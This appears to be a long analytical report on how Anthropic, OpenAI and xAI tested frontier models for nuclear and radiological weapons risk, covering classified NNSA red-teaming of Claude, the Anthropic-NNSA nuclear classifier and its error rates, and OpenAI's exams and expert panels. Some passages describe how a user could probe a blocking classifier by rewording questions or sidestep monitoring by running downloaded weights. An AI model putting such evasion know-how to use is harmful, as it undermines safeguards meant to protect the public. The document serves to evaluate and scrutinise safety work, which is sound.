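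Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published that August, has no passage on NNSA. Anthropic considered the model too small an advance to need a full set of tests. It ran no new pre-release evaluations with outside government partners and relied on the earlier ones for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did run its own automated audit, in which one Claude model played a user and another responded. The scenarios included a user who wanted help acquiring nuclear weapons. Such an audit can measure whether a model is willing to help, but not whether its help would be useful.

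Anthropic's November *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 again has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic also admits in the card that it has a limited understanding of what would help a state biological weapons programme, partly because of "information access restrictions". If secrecy leaves the company unsure about biology, where it runs its own tests, it can hardly know more about nuclear programmes.

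The nuclear paragraph barely changed between Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Anthropic deleted a repeated word and added a link to its post about the classifier. It released several stronger models in those nine months, but the paragraph is so general that readers can't learn from it how any of them performed.

The text around the paragraph did change. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic warned that it kept some thresholds and results for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons private. It omitted this warning when it introduced the same group of tests for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also became less confident that its models were far from being able to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. In May 2025 it described them as "significantly far away" from that level, but by February 2026 it judged only that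 they were "short of" it and added that the margin was narrowing. It based this change on biological tests. Readers could not know whether NNSA's metrics had moved in the same direction.

Later that month, Anthropic's safety policy stopped listing nuclear weapons among its priority risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under a new version of the policy, covers four categories, two on chemical and biological weapons and the others on sabotage by AI models and automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, likewise has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear or radiological ones, and its headings use the abbreviation CB in place of CBRN.

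A possible reason is that, under the Risk Report's criteria, Anthropic gives priority to threats that are likely and very damaging, and to which AI adds something that other technologies do not. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less harmful, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Nuclear terrorism would rank low on some of these criteria, because no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon and a chatbot cannot supply the material. The 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products may also have affected what the company could report by July.

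Under the old policy, an alarming report from NNSA could in principle have put a model over a CBRN threshold and triggered stronger safeguards. The new policy's four categories include no nuclear threshold, so such a report could not trigger safeguards in this way. The omission does not prove that Anthropic stopped caring about nuclear risks or that NNSA stopped testing. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act may cover those risks.

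### What an outsider can conclude

Cleared experts questioned Claude for most of a year, possibly longer, which makes this a more serious test than a company without such experts could run. But Anthropic and NNSA have not published a score, question set or threshold. They also have not said how many experts took part or whether they compared Claude's answers with what a person could find through a search engine. Without that comparison, even a high score would not show uplift.

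The closest thing to a public result is the later decision to build a classifier, which has more than one possible explanation. Claude may have given answers that worried the testers. Or it may have performed poorly, and NNSA may have expected later models to do better and wanted monitoring in place by then. In either case, the agency is unlikely to have made the effort if it considered the risk negligible.

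Anthropic's decision to keep releasing models is weaker evidence, because Anthropic has never published what result would have stopped a release. The metrics may have been reassuring, but outsiders cannot tell whether the models passed comfortably, barely passed, or had no fixed standard to meet.

### Withholding the results, or publishing a summary

There are good reasons to keep the questions and detailed scores secret. Anyone with an account could use Claude 3 Sonnet, so would-be weapon builders could have learned from a published score how far to trust it. If NNSA had announced that Claude answered nine out of ten questions correctly in some area of weapon design, a small group that could not tell a sound idea from a bad one would have known that Claude usually could. Such a group could also compare scores for successive models to decide which version to use.

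Without revealing anything about weapons, NNSA could publish which models it tested, when, how many hours its experts spent and whether the refusals were switched on. Outsiders could then at least judge how hard the testers had tried.

Livermore set a precedent for publishing a verdict when it treated the success of the Nth Country Experiment as unclassified and kept nearly everything else about it secret. NNSA could likewise announce in one sentence whether Claude gave significant help beyond public sources. The precedent is imperfect, since a small group could not consult the Livermore physicists but could consult Claude, and a finding that Claude did help would tell such a group that it was worth consulting. NNSA could publish only the reassuring verdicts, but then readers could infer a bad result from its silence about a later model. This is probably the best argument against publishing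 even one sentence. NNSA could wait until Anthropic had withdrawn a model from use, although readers would reasonably assume that its successors contained at least as much knowledge.

Secrecy is harder to justify for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones, since little of the relevant knowledge is Restricted Data. Anthropic discusses both in one paragraph and says NNSA limited its feedback to protect nuclear information. Some radiological findings may well be sensitive for other reasons, such as revealing poorly guarded radioactive sources. But NNSA could assess the two subjects separately and publish more about the radiological one.

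Most of this is for the government to decide. Anthropic can choose what to leave out of results it owns, and it redacted an entire appendix of its Risk Report for public safety. But it cannot publish nuclear findings that NNSA never gave it. It could state in each system card whether NNSA had tested that model before release, unless its agreement with NNSA forbids this. A congressional committee with the right clearances could check the rest in private.

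## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and NNSA

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier, a model that labels text, separates benign conversations with Claude from those that might concern the development of a nuclear weapon. After the red-teaming, NNSA's specialists knew which questions were worrying and Anthropic had the conversations, but neither could simply share what it had with the other.

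### How the two sides built it

NNSA used what its staff had learned from questioning Claude to write a list of risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic writes that NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. NNSA presumably left out the most revealing indicators, which could also have helped someone build a weapon. Neither side has published the list, so outsiders cannot tell how much any omissions weakened the classifier.

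Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. Such a system usually gives each conversation a score and flags those above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones. A classifier can consider the whole conversation, so it need not flag every student who types "plutonium", as a keyword search would.

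Anthropic and NNSA also needed conversations to test the classifier on. Real ones would have been best, but Anthropic could not show them to NNSA. Instead, NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked the scores against each prompt's intended label. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

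Labeling prompts as concerning was safer for NNSA than marking technical answers as correct, which can confirm a secret. A label reveals much less, because people can ask concerning questions that are full of mistakes. Still, after several hundred labels, Anthropic would have had a fair idea of what NNSA considers concerning, and NNSA must have decided that this was acceptable.

Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list and the test from NNSA's examples, so a good score shows mainly that the classifier applies NNSA's idea of a suspicious conversation. If a real weapon-builder would ask about something missing from both the list and the examples, the test would not reveal the gap. NNSA could look for such gaps by running the classifier in the Top Secret cloud on classified questions that Anthropic had never seen, then telling the company only the detection rate. Neither side has mentioned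 such a test.

It is also unclear whether the classifier covers radiological weapons. Anthropic describes the indicators as signs of nuclear weapons development and does not mention radiological devices. In the trade press report *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, Salem (2025) writes that the work would also keep users from getting help with a dirty bomb, a radiological weapon that uses conventional explosives. A classifier that covered dirty bombs would be harder to build, because many people ask about radioactive sources as part of their jobs.

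### What the test figures mean

In Anthropic's preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. It missed the remaining 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts. Axios first reported this figure as the share of harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its article. A false positive rate that high would give reviewers a great many harmless conversations to check. Missed prompts add nothing to reviewers' work, but they let some dangerous conversations through.

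The three percentages also show roughly what the test consisted of. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, all of its errors were misses, and these came to 3.8 per cent of all prompts. They were also 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning. (Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the true share could be anywhere from 71 to 75 per cent.)

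If the test used about 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and only about 80 were benign. A slightly larger test fits the percentages better. With 315 prompts, for example, the classifier would have missed 12 of 230 concerning prompts and passed all 85 benign ones. These counts are estimates calculated from the percentages.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of benign prompts would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.963^80) of getting all 80 right. A perfect score therefore rules out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only false positive rates above about 3.7 per cent. The detection rate is less uncertain because it was measured on a larger sample of 230 concerning prompts. The classifier missed 12 of them, so the true rate for prompts of the same kind is probably between 91 and 97 per cent.

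Even these ranges are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the prompts were independent, but Anthropic generated the prompts from a smaller set of examples, so many may have resembled one another. If the 300 prompts were spread over several rounds of testing, the final round had fewer than 300. Anthropic also kept revising the classifier in response to the results. Unless it set some prompts aside until the end, the final figures partly measure how well the classifier had been fitted to the test prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, but did not say whether these were separate sets.

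Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". The test was too small to support such a broad statement, although Anthropic did call it preliminary. A 94.8 per cent detection rate is a respectable start, given that the company had to rely on someone else's list for this subject.

### Why rarity makes the task harder

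Most of the test prompts were concerning, but hardly any conversations in real use are. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare, and only a tiny part of those can involve someone who wants a weapon. When concerning conversations are that rare, even a small false positive rate means the classifier flags far more harmless conversations than concerning ones.

In a hypothetical case where users hold one million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 are concerning, a classifier with Anthropic's detection rate would catch about 95 of the 100. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other 999,900, it would produce about 10,000 false flags, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 800 hours. The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, all compatible with Anthropic's test.

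| False positive rate (hypothetical) | False flags | Real catches | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | about 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | about 1 in 12 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | about 1 in 106 |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 95 | about 1 in 390 |

Whether the tool is accurate enough to act on, or useful only as a first filter, depends on its false positive rate, which the test hardly measured. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would need to run around 3,000 benign prompts without an error. For 0.01 per cent it would need around 30,000. It could generate that many by machine, but NNSA's experts could not check them all by hand.

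The headline accuracy of 96 per cent is even less informative, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that never flagged anything would have correctly classified only 27 per cent of Anthropic's test prompts, but 99.99 per cent of the hypothetical conversations.

The detection rate may not carry over to real use either, because the classifier's misses are probably not random. If they were, and a person asked for help in several conversations, the classifier would almost certainly flag at least one. But someone who happens to find a way of asking that the classifier misses can keep asking that way.

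### What happened on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It has not published the percentage. The classifier can catch only what is in the traffic it checks, so if it covered a tenth of conversations, it would check only about ten of the hundred concerning ones in the example above, however accurate it was.

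Anthropic reported that the classifier worked well on real conversations, although these were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones. It also reported false positives, which the test had not produced. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic doesn't name the events, but they were probably the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If so, the classifier had been running for about two months before the public heard of it.

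These mistakes are understandable because newspaper readers' questions share much of their vocabulary with a weapon-builder's. People following the news from Iran would have wanted to know about enrichment and how close a country was to a bomb. A proliferation specialist would recognise these as a newspaper reader's questions. Anthropic wrote the benign test prompts before those events and may have included too few like them.

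Anthropic corrected the errors in a second step it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews flagged conversations together. When many people ask similar questions about the same news story, their conversations look much less suspicious as a group than each might alone. According to Anthropic, the extra context was enough to identify the conversations as harmless.

This is a sensible way to look for rare threats, since a first step that takes little computing can raise many false flags as long as a second step removes most of them. But the second step could also dismiss a real threat, such as a person who wants a weapon and asks about it during a news event, along with the conversations prompted by the news. Anthropic has published no figures on how often the second step wrongly clears a conversation, so the 94.8 per cent describes only the first step.

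The best evidence that the classifier can catch someone came by accident, when it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers. They were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. Because they could not have adjusted their prompts to it, this was a fairer trial than the synthetic test. But the trial was small, and Anthropic does not say how many prompts it involved or whether the classifier missed any. Red-teamers' prompts may also be easier to spot than those of someone with a reason to hide what they are doing.

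Anthropic's post does not describe the classifier detecting an ordinary user with bad intentions. There may have been no such users, or the company may have had reasons not to discuss them. Anthropic would have to check unflagged conversations to find out how many concerning ones the classifier misses. Reviewers could read a random sample, but concerning conversations are so rare that reviewers might read a hundred thousand without finding one. Adding test conversations to the traffic, as the red-teamers did unintentionally, would be much more efficient.

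### Flagging or blocking

Anthropic's own post describes using the classifier only for monitoring. The classifier identifies concerning conversations as they happen, and the company's other systems then examine them. The post does not mention Claude ending a conversation because of a flag, nor does it explain what happens to a user once Anthropic has confirmed the flag. Several news reports, however, described the classifier as a barrier. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it "can block" concerning conversations and gave building nuclear reactors as an example, although reactors are among the subjects the classifier is supposed to allow. Salem also wrote that Anthropic planned to block concerning conversations.

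Anthropic does block conversations on other subjects. Under the stronger safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, classifiers trained to block dangerous uses work in real time, and more powerful ones check afterwards for attempts to get around the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about a more capable model released in 2026, explains that Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives in biology, which meant that legitimate users had their requests blocked and sent to a weaker model. The company considered this better than risking a catastrophe.

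Monitoring is less strict than blocking, but it reveals less about what the nuclear classifier detects because it flags conversations without telling the user. A user whose question is blocked learns that it was flagged. By rewording the question and trying again, a patient user could work out much of what NNSA considers suspicious, including which details matter most. The drawback of monitoring is that Claude may already have answered by the time someone looks at the conversation, unless its trained refusals have stopped it.

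Monitoring also burdens honest users less than blocking does. In the hypothetical million conversations, a blocking classifier with a 1 per cent false positive rate would turn away 10,000 people with legitimate questions. A monitoring classifier would send the same 10,000 conversations for further review, which most users would never notice. Some would mind if they found out, since a student has reason to dislike being examined as a possible weapon-builder. How much that matters depends on whether people or only other software review the conversations.

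There is no clear sign that the classifier has since begun to block requests. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page current in autumn 2026, lists the kinds of request that the company's newest models may block or hand to a weaker one: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology with dangerous uses, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and some work on developing AI models. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. This is weak evidence, because the page explains why users get switched to another model and doesn't cover every safeguard. But it is consistent with Anthropic's system cards, which stopped covering nuclear risks earlier in the year. It is not publicly known whether the classifier still runs.

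### Sharing it with other developers

Anthropic presented the work as a blueprint for the industry and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most capable models. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

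It is unclear what other developers would implement. In its posts, Anthropic writes of sharing an "approach" and making "resources" available, and describes other developers as building similar safeguards in partnership with NNSA. The approach is easy to copy because anyone can read about it, but the indicators are more valuable, and NNSA decides who may see them. A developer that received the indicators could build a classifier in its own format and check it against NNSA's labels, while one that had only the description would have to persuade NNSA to repeat the work.

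The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. The Forum's news list shows that it had also announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, so its members had a way to pass on sensitive material. But neither the workstream's page nor *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the Forum's January update, names a developer that has adopted the classifier. The update mentions classifiers in half a sentence, as one possible safeguard, and links to Anthropic's post.

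Another company may have adopted it without saying so. The Forum warns that publications on this subject can be hazardous and says it will release material only after expert review. A company might also not want to disclose which conversations it monitors. Still, Anthropic publicised its classifier without apparent harm, and a second developer could have briefly confirmed that it had one too. The lack of any such announcement more than a year later suggests that adoption has been limited.

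Even if all six members adopted the classifier, it would protect only models that run on their servers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without monitoring. A state weapons programme could do the same, and would have good reasons to keep its questions off an American company's computers anyway. The classifier is therefore most likely to catch people who lack the skill or caution to use something else, a group that may include many would-be terrorists.

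### Whether the classifier meets a real risk

Some critics doubt that there is anything for the classifier to prevent. For *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article published two months after the announcement, Gault (2025) interviewed Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group. In a passage reproduced on the institute's website, Khlaaf considers Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to give away and the classifier is pointless.

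Khlaaf is very probably right about the training data, apart from the occasional document that officials declassified by mistake. But her conclusion does not follow, because the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no access to nuclear secrets either, and a model could in principle combine public facts as they did.

A weaker form of Khlaaf's argument holds up better. A model trained on unreliable public sources may repeat their errors with complete confidence. If Claude does this, the classifier protects the public from bad advice. NNSA's tests in the Top Secret cloud should have shown whether it does, but the results are secret, so neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can settle the question with public evidence. Her phrase about a magic trick describes the public's position fairly well, because people have seen a safeguard but cannot check whether the danger ever existed.

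Anthropic justifies the classifier mostly by what future models might do. It writes that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. This is a reasonable argument for building the tool early, because Anthropic and NNSA needed a year of testing before they could start on it. The argument would be more persuasive if either had said what level of ability they were worried about and how far the models were from it.

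The classifier might also be useful with a model that knows nothing dangerous. Someone who asks Claude for help with a bomb reveals an interest in building one, whether or not the answer is useful, and the classifier can flag the request. Anthropic does not make this argument, perhaps because it would mean presenting the product as a way to monitor its customers.

Specialists in nuclear security also question whether knowledge is the right thing to guard. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, summarise discussions between these specialists and AI developers. They write that a group without state backing might be able to build a crude device from public information, and that its main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. On this view, a model that helped the group obtain the material would be more worrying than one that told it how to build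 the device.

The discussions therefore focused on theft from nuclear facilities and sabotage that would release radiation. Participants thought AI would mostly help an attacker choose a target and plan, by drawing conclusions from large amounts of public information that few people could work through unaided. Some pointed out that software could sift large amounts of data before the latest models existed, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

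A classifier for conversations about weapons development might well miss requests for help with stealing nuclear material. Someone planning a theft may never mention weapon design, and many of their questions would be about guards, fences and computer networks, like those of any other thief. According to the Frontier Model Forum, experts can identify inherently dangerous knowledge in biology or chemistry, but find this difficult in nuclear security because the risks overlap so much with those to other infrastructure. NNSA's indicators may include signs of an interest in stealing material, but Anthropic's description does not suggest that they do.

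The Forum's update also argues that developers can avoid the need for highly classified weapons information by focusing on the protection of materials and facilities. But it later lists secrecy as an obstacle to this work, since information about security procedures and weak points is often sensitive or classified too. Developers who shift their focus from weapon design to facility security would still need restricted information, held by plant operators and regulators in many countries.

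The Forum suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the facilities' own defences than on the abilities of AI models. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because it would leave them with less to do, and they paid for the workshops behind Lackner and Kara's paper. But specialists with no connection to AI had been making the underlying claim about the difficulty of getting nuclear material for decades before the Forum existed. The claim applies mainly to terrorist groups. A government that can already produce the material could benefit more from help with the design.

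Khlaaf also has a broader complaint, that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm that existing models do. She says this in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, a news article that the AI Now Institute excerpts. The article mentions fraud schemes, attempts to write malware and a theft of Mexican government data, all involving Claude. Her complaint would be a strong objection to this classifier if the tool had taken up a large share of the company's safety staff. From the outside, it looks like a modest addition to a monitoring system that Anthropic already needed for fraud and malware, and NNSA specialists' time was probably scarcer than that of Anthropic's safety staff.

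## What developers tested with unclassified material

A developer without access to classified test questions can write its own from open sources. OpenAI did this in late 2024 and early 2025. It could publish far more about its tests than Anthropic could about NNSA's. The tests covered o1 and o3-mini, models that reason through a problem before answering, and deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

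For all three sets of results, OpenAI cautioned that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not properly assess some steps in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) came out in December, a few weeks after the public learned that NNSA was already testing Claude on classified questions.

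### Two exams and a panel of experts

OpenAI gave its models two multiple-choice exams. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to nonproliferation, such as reactor physics, enrichment and the theft of radioactive material. The second has 87 harder questions that require expert or tacit knowledge, calculations, or connections between fields. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, wrote both.

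According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, from February 2025, the questions cannot be found online, which matters because deep research can browse the web. When OpenAI tested the model on published hacking exercises, it found solutions or hints to some of them online. Excluding those attempts, its success rate on the professional-level exercises fell from 29.6 to 17.7 per cent.

OpenAI also had specialists question versions of o1 and o3-mini without trained refusals in free conversation. For o1, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team found nine experts with experience in industry and government. The experts studied OpenAI's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), took a 20-question quiz on them and then rated each conversation. The *o3-mini System Card* reports that Scale, which supplies data and human testers to AI developers, recruited ten experts for that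 model.

| Model | Score on the 87 questions | Expert conversations | Low | Medium | First rated High, later lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70% | 42 | 32 | 10 | 4 (already counted under Low or Medium) |
| o3-mini | about 10% worse than o1 | 123 | 61 | 54 | 8 (not counted under Low or Medium) |
| Deep research | 74% | none reported | – | – | – |

OpenAI concluded each time that the model could not "meaningfully assist" in developing a radiological or nuclear weapon, as far as it could test. It rated o1's risk in this area Low.

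### Reading the results

A Low rating for o1 is surprising when the experts rated ten of its conversations Medium. In biology, OpenAI used Medium for a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and High for one that could help novices create it. If the nuclear levels were similar, o1 gave a specialist some real help in about a quarter of the conversations. OpenAI seems to have chosen Low because the released version of o1 refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating. The rating therefore describes a model whose refusals work, and gives little idea of what nuclear knowledge the model contained. A determined user of the released version would disguise their requests, but the experts had no need to, because they wrote those prompts for a version that did not refuse.

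The review process also could only correct ratings that were too high. For o1, OpenAI sent every conversation rated High or above to further experts, who lowered all four ratings. The o3-mini reviewers lowered all eight ratings they reviewed. These decisions may have been right, but OpenAI doesn't describe a second review of the conversations rated Low, where an expert might have missed something.

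The two panels are also hard to compare. The experts rated 24 per cent of o1's conversations Medium, but at least 44 per cent of o3-mini's. Yet o3-mini did worse than o1 on the harder exam and about the same on the easier one. The most likely explanation is that the second panel asked more pointed questions or rated more strictly, so the change of experts may have affected the ratings more than the change of model did.

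The exam scores are less subjective but not very precise. On the 87-question exam, o1 scored 70 per cent (about 61 correct answers) and deep research scored 74 per cent (about 64). With so few questions, the margin of error on each score is about ten percentage points. Deep research's lead of 3 per cent on the 222-question exam is also too small to mean much. The clearest difference in the published results is o1's lead of 20 per cent over the older GPT-4o on the longer exam.

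The score of 70 per cent is also hard to interpret because OpenAI published no human score for comparison. For one of its biology exams, which also tested tacit knowledge, OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 57 per cent and a consensus of experts scored 80 per cent, so readers can tell that the models did better than a typical expert but worse than a group of them. On the nuclear exam, 70 per cent could be what a good graduate student would score with a textbook, or more than most nuclear engineers would score.

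Multiple choice also makes the task easier. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70 per cent. A would-be weapon builder has no list of options and needs the model to produce the answer. OpenAI rewrote 108 published multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols so that models had to answer in their own words, which it considered harder and more realistic. It did not do this for the nuclear questions, perhaps because checking free answers would have taken scarce experts a long time.

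OpenAI's tests may also have understated what its models could do. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that the card's data did not come from the version of o1 that OpenAI released, and that o1 did implausibly badly on many of the safety tests. This criticism was about the card as a whole, not the nuclear section in particular. OpenAI itself described its results as probable lower bounds, because better prompting or additional tools could bring out more ability. A lower bound is poor evidence that a model is safe, though it can help show that a model is dangerous.

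### From a tracked risk to a research category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, put nuclear and radiological threats in one tracked category with chemical and biological ones. The *Preparedness Framework* dated 15 April 2025, two months after the deep research card, kept chemical and biological risks on the tracked list but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new group called research categories.

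For a tracked category, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, tests each major new model against them and requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. For a research category, it promises to work on threat models and better tests, review the findings periodically and publish summaries where feasible. If a model shows worrying nuclear capabilities, that therefore no longer triggers a fixed set of requirements. OpenAI says only that it might strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling".

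Under the new framework, OpenAI tests tracked capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the result should reflect what the model can do. The rule does not cover research categories, so the demotion also excluded nuclear tests from a change that would have addressed the main problem with o1's Low rating.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

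OpenAI does not say which criteria nuclear risk fails. It says that basic information on weapon design is public, but building a working weapon takes considerable expertise, which is classified. It adds that a builder also needs fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study weapons development "outside a classified context". A nuclear explosion meets the criteria on severity and immediacy. The need for material and equipment affects whether there is a plausible path to harm, while classification affects whether OpenAI can measure the risk.

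Secrecy makes the risk harder to see, but not necessarily smaller. It is still reasonable for a company to spend less of its testing effort on something it cannot measure. Elsewhere, though, OpenAI has responded to uncertainty with more caution. It writes in its later *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, so it cannot apply the same caution there. In its defence, permanent caution would also block many legitimate questions.

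Secrecy is also a weaker reason for giving radiological risk lower priority, since little radiological knowledge is Restricted Data. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological risks as related but distinct, and plans to prioritize nuclear research because it expects nuclear attacks to be much more severe. That ranking of harms is hard to dispute, but the plan prioritizes the subject that is harder for OpenAI to study without the government.

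Outside reaction to the change was mild. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an otherwise critical commentary, calls the demotion a change the writer "can live with", on the grounds that biology is by far the biggest of the four threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* briefly welcomes the research categories as a group.

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document does cover nuclear and radiological risks. It also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A radiological attack on a city centre could plausibly cause that much damage because the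 clean-up would be expensive.

The detailed risk tiers do not match this broader scope. OpenAI defines Tier 2 as meaningful help for novices in creating "known biological or chemical threats", and the examples for Tier 3 are also biological. Under a literal reading, a model that gave a novice excellent help with a nuclear or radiological device would stay in Tier 1, alongside models that offer only a small advantage over a search engine. OpenAI would surely not apply the text so mechanically. Still, OpenAI repeats almost word for word its 2025 explanation that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified context, and again promises to consult national security officials on how to assess the risk.

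By then the Department of Energy and AI companies were working together on classified systems. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes the use of frontier AI models on a classified supercomputer and names OpenAI as one of the laboratory's partners. The laboratory uses the models for its own research. OpenAI's May 2026 framework does not mention any nuclear risk test on a classified system.

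### The argument from materials

Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its priority risks in February 2026. In a footnote to its Risk Report, it explains that it shortened CBRN to CB because knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas nuclear and radiological threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". Anthropic says the change is "for the time being" and that it is working closely with the Department of Energy to model nuclear risks properly.

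xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went further. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August, reports that the model's biology knowledge significantly exceeded that of human experts, but also that xAI does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. It points to the strong existing regimes against the spread of weapons and considers that its models generally pose a low risk of enabling malicious use. This reasoning does not depend on anything about Grok 4. It would justify skipping the tests for any later model, however capable.

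All three companies thus rely at least partly on the difficulty of getting the physical material. This argument is strong for small groups seeking nuclear weapons, and OpenAI adds that facilities for producing fissile material are hard to hide. Biological attackers face no barrier as strong, which is a good reason to put most testing effort into biology.

The argument is much weaker for radiological weapons, because the material can come from hospitals and factories. The regimes xAI refers to exist mainly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

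The argument also assumes that a model helps only with the design. OpenAI's harder exam also covered evading radiation detectors, sabotaging nuclear facilities, and acquiring radioactive material legally or illegally. Most of its topics concerned getting past physical barriers or attacking facilities, and only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, were mainly about developing a nuclear weapon. If o1 did well on the acquisition questions, the difficulty of getting the material is less reassuring than OpenAI suggests. The argument stands if o1 did badly on those questions and well on enrichment, but OpenAI published only the overall score, so readers can't check.

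The case for keeping NNSA's results private also applies to scores by topic, but OpenAI could still use those scores internally. It could have kept radiological risk on the tracked list, measured it with the parts of the exam on radioactive sources and facilities, and moved only nuclear weapons off the list.

### Questions that outsiders would not ask

Public benchmarks do not necessarily fill the gap. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which OpenAI used in its biology tests, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, but no nuclear or radiological section. OpenAI also treats it as contaminated, because the questions are public and the answers may have been in models' training data. Deep research scored 90 per cent on the biology questions. OpenAI kept Hecla's exams private, which avoids contamination but prevents outsiders from judging the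 quality of the questions or running the exams on another company's model.

Even a private, well-written exam measures only part of what a weapon builder needs. A high score shows that the model has learned a good deal of nuclear engineering, but not that it gives uplift. OpenAI came closer to measuring uplift in biology, when it had six experts use o1 for a week to help them answer long questions. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, mostly because it made searching faster, but only two said it had significantly helped them find information they would not have found online. A similar exercise with radiation-safety specialists would require no classified information if the tasks avoided weapon design.

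An average score also doesn't show how mistakes add up over a project. If a plan had ten steps and a model got each one right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole plan right less than 3 per cent of the time. A user who could spot the mistakes would do much better, but other users might never learn which step had failed. Anthropic says it is similarly hard in biology to tell from strong test results how much a model would really help an attacker over months. This is partly because experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and partly because Anthropic has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

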